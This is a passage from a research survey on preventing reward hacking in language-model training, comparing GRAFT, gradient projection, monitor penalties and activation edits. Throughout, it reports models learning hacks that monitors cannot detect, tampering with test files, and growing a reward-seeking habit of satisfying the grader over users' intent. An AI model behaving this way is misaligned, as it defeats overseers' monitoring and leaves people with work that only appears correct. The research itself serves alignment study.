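Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT in six simple environments on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In one, the model answers factual questions and earns a bonus for adding certain filler words, one of which the monitor does not flag. Penalising or discarding flagged responses produced models that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. GRAFT reduced both detectable and undetectable hacking to near zero, but models trained with it often performed worse on the task than those trained with the penalty. They still hacked less than the penalty-trained models when the monitor missed up to 90 percent of the hacks it could recognise.

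The anchor training mattered much more in the six simple environments than in the arithmetic puzzle. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of the six and below the starting model's in a third. On the puzzle, dropping it made no significant difference to hacking, which was 0.4 percent without it and 1.6 percent with it. A loophole-free environment may be hard to find in practice, but in the six simple environments Ward's team instead used the original environment with a penalty on flagged responses, and that worked.

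GRAFT's results also depend on which hacks the monitor catches. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60 percent of the time.

The largest test used Qwen3-32B, but with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Half the training examples contained hacks, and a simulated monitor had labelled a fifth of those. The GRAFT model never hacked on 99 new tasks when the prompt explicitly asked for hacks. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30 percent of them. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

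GRAFT's advantage over the penalty may be smaller in ordinary use. Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors where penalties fail, and did not measure how often that happens in practice. Their monitors for reinforcement learning were simple rules, not language models. When they changed the puzzle so that only half the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

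### What GRAFT's results predict for projection

GRAFT did not test gradient projection. The closest alternative in its reinforcement learning experiments was preventative steering, which changes activations. In the puzzle, steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

Discarding flagged responses is a better guide to what projection would do. When different responses have perpendicular gradients, projection neither encourages nor discourages a flagged cheat, so the update is the same as if the developer had dropped it from the batch. In the six simple environments, dropping flagged responses left high rates of undetectable hacking. Real responses share features, so the two methods are only approximately equivalent, but projection would probably have left much of that hacking too.

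One explanation of GRAFT's success also counts against projection. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already using the flagged hack has little to gain from discovering others. On the puzzle, the unflagged kinds of hack never emerged while the removable neurons were active. GRAFT lets the flagged hack become more frequent and deletes it later. Projection would hold it at its starting rate of about 2 percent, so the model could still gain reward by discovering the other kinds.

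Two further explanations have been proposed. The removable neurons may make unflagged hacks likely too, so that those hacks produce smaller updates, or the neurons may absorb most of the update from each unflagged hack. Neither explanation applies to projection, which has no removable neurons.

If the three hacks share a mechanism, as they might since all of them involve changing files that the model should leave alone, removing g_B would also slow the unflagged kinds. But by the formula above, a penalty strong enough to eliminate the flagged hack should slow them even more, and the unflagged kind still reached 26 percent. If the hacks mainly compete instead, projection should do somewhat better than the penalty on the unflagged kinds and worse on the flagged one.

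No published study seems to compare projection directly with a penalty and also count unflagged misbehaviour. Deng and colleagues come closest, but their experiment had a single known loophole. Running their trusted-direction method on the arithmetic puzzle, alongside one-sided projection and the existing alternatives, would show whether either kind of projection can stop hacks that no monitor flags.

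### Directions that are not the gradient of a score

Results about penalties do not carry over to a direction taken from activations or fixed in advance, because removing that direction does not optimize against any monitor's current score. The effects of removing it need to be tested separately.

Nadaf (2026) studied emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B before any such fine-tuning and had it read the same answers twice, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activations between the two readings to define a small "persona" subspace.

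Removing this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient instead, the share was 26.6 percent, against 26.7 percent without the edit. The two tests trained different sets of weights, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the gradient result agrees with Grant and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which removing an "evil" direction from the gradient had no effect.

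The activation edit also reduced the model's score for the narrow behaviour it was being trained on from 0.90 to zero. A safety developer might welcome this, since the training data was bad advice. Some fall was inevitable because the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result. A model trained on harmless data under the same edit kept a perfect score.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a better trade-off from a penalty on strengthening a small, fixed set of internal features, selected because they control the misaligned behaviour. Across six kinds of fine-tuning data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent without hurting the target task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers, so a test that ended early would have missed it.

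### Skills that share the direction

Projection can also remove progress on skills the developer wants. If S is such a skill, with gradient g_S, the formula for unflagged misbehaviour applies with S in place of U, so the projection changes progress on S by −ηλ_t(g_B · g_S). The loss is largest for skills that resemble the misbehaviour. For example, a model may use much the same knowledge to tamper with tests as to write and repair them.

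A developer who sees only average reward can miss a severe loss of this kind. Suppose all three gradients have length 1. The task gradient has a cosine of 0.16 with g_B and 0.05 with g_S, and g_B has a cosine of 0.3 with g_S. Projection reduces the immediate gain in reward by only 2.6 percent, but it subtracts 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048 from the skill's progress of 0.05, a loss of 96 percent.

Nadaf measured such a loss with a constraint on the weights. The fine-tuned models' weight changes shared a small set of directions, and Nadaf prevented changes along those directions in a new run. The model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers, measured in log-probabilities, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when the constraint used random directions, a result of borderline statistical significance. The share of misaligned answers fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 percent.

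The same constraint greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a competent villain on request, which a novelist might want. On a similar log-probability scale, that ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. This is a poor trade-off, and it comes from the experiment that most resembles projection against a fixed weight subspace.

Wu and Tang tested for lost skills by applying each intervention in training runs that had no loophole. These runs had almost no cheating to prevent, so any loss of skill is a side effect of the intervention. The table shows the share of problems solved. The models trained on LeetCode problems, while HumanEval and MBPP are separate sets of short programming tasks.

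| Model and intervention, no loophole | LeetCode (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, none | 15.2 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, direction removed from activations | 12.6 | 65.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, reward changed by shortcut score | 15.0 | 67.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 6.8 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed from activations | 6.6 | 51.2 | 40.0 |
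| Llama-3.2-3B, reward changed by shortcut score | 6.8 | 50.6 | 48.8 |

Removing the direction from activations lowered Phi's scores by about three points on two of the three tests and did not consistently lower Llama's. Wu and Tang consider the differences between methods small enough to be due to chance. But all three tests measure coding, and shortcut-taking might share a direction with some skill other than coding, such as making a quick estimate when the user wants only a rough answer.

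Hacking also reduces a model's skills, so the choice of baseline matters. Phi scored 57.3 percent on HumanEval after training with the loophole open and nothing to prevent cheating, compared with 68.2 percent after training without the loophole. The higher score is the fairer baseline for methods that prevent cheating, because almost any of them will look good compared with the lower one.

### Behaviour outside the training tasks

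A developer measures B on the training tasks, but people will use the model on other tasks. Low gradient conflict in training is weak evidence that the model will do well on those, since Mueller and colleagues found almost no relation between conflict and accuracy on new images.

Ward and colleagues took the models trained on the arithmetic puzzle and tested them on HumanEval and LeetCode problems they had set up to allow cheating. The table combines all the kinds of hack they recorded.

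| Training | HumanEval: hacks (%) | HumanEval: solves (%) | LeetCode: hacks (%) | LeetCode: tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| No intervention | 29.2 | 44.6 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| Preventative steering | 18.0 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 19.0 |
| Reward penalty | 7.4 | 70.7 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0 | 61.1 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 31.3 |
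| Anchor environment only | 0.7 | 75.1 | 8.8 | 46.4 |

The penalty eliminated every flagged hack in training, but the resulting models still hacked on 39 percent of the LeetCode problems. Most of those hacks were impossible in the puzzle, so the models had not simply reused a hack from training. The estimate is rough because it comes from only three seeds, and the standard error for the most common kind of hack was about 10 points. The LeetCode results also favour GRAFT and the anchor-only models, because both were trained on honest LeetCode problems.

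The spread depended on how much the new task looked like the puzzle. Ward and colleagues gave the two test environments nearly the same format as the puzzle. They also tested the GRAFT model, with its removable neurons still in place, on five prompt formats that differed more. In four of the five, the model's hacking rate was within about 2 points of the starting model's. Deleting the neurons brought no benefit in those formats and lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

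Emergent misalignment spreads much further when it occurs, but it does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on narrow bad data and found it consistently in only two. It tended to appear in larger models and late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In their medical experiments, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases. Stopping early would also leave less time in which training updates could bypass a projection.

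### Traits that pay in every environment

Companies train large language models in many environments at once, each with its own loopholes and perhaps its own monitor. Projecting against every monitor's gradient could limit each known hack while a more general trait grows, such as reward-seeking, the tendency to work out what the grader rewards and provide it.

The rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests why training in varied environments would favour a trait that appears in all of them. Suppose a model trains equally in 50 environments and uses a trick in half its responses in the only environment where the trick works. The trick then appears in 1 percent of all responses. A habit of reasoning about the grader that appears in 1 percent of responses in every environment gains log-weight just as fast if it brings the same advantage. The trick looks alarming in its own environment,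 where it is 50 times as common as the habit is in any environment.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops this kind of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

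The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so the different results don't settle whether variety is the cause.

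Projection would affect reward-seeking only where it overlaps with the flagged hacks. If the model reasons about its grader mainly when it is about to cheat in a way the monitor catches, g_B will include part of that habit and projection will slow its growth. But the same reasoning can lead to an unflagged hack, or to an honest answer that matches what the grader checks, and those responses still earn full reward. To find out whether the habit is growing, a developer has to measure it directly, preferably in environments where the model has never trained.
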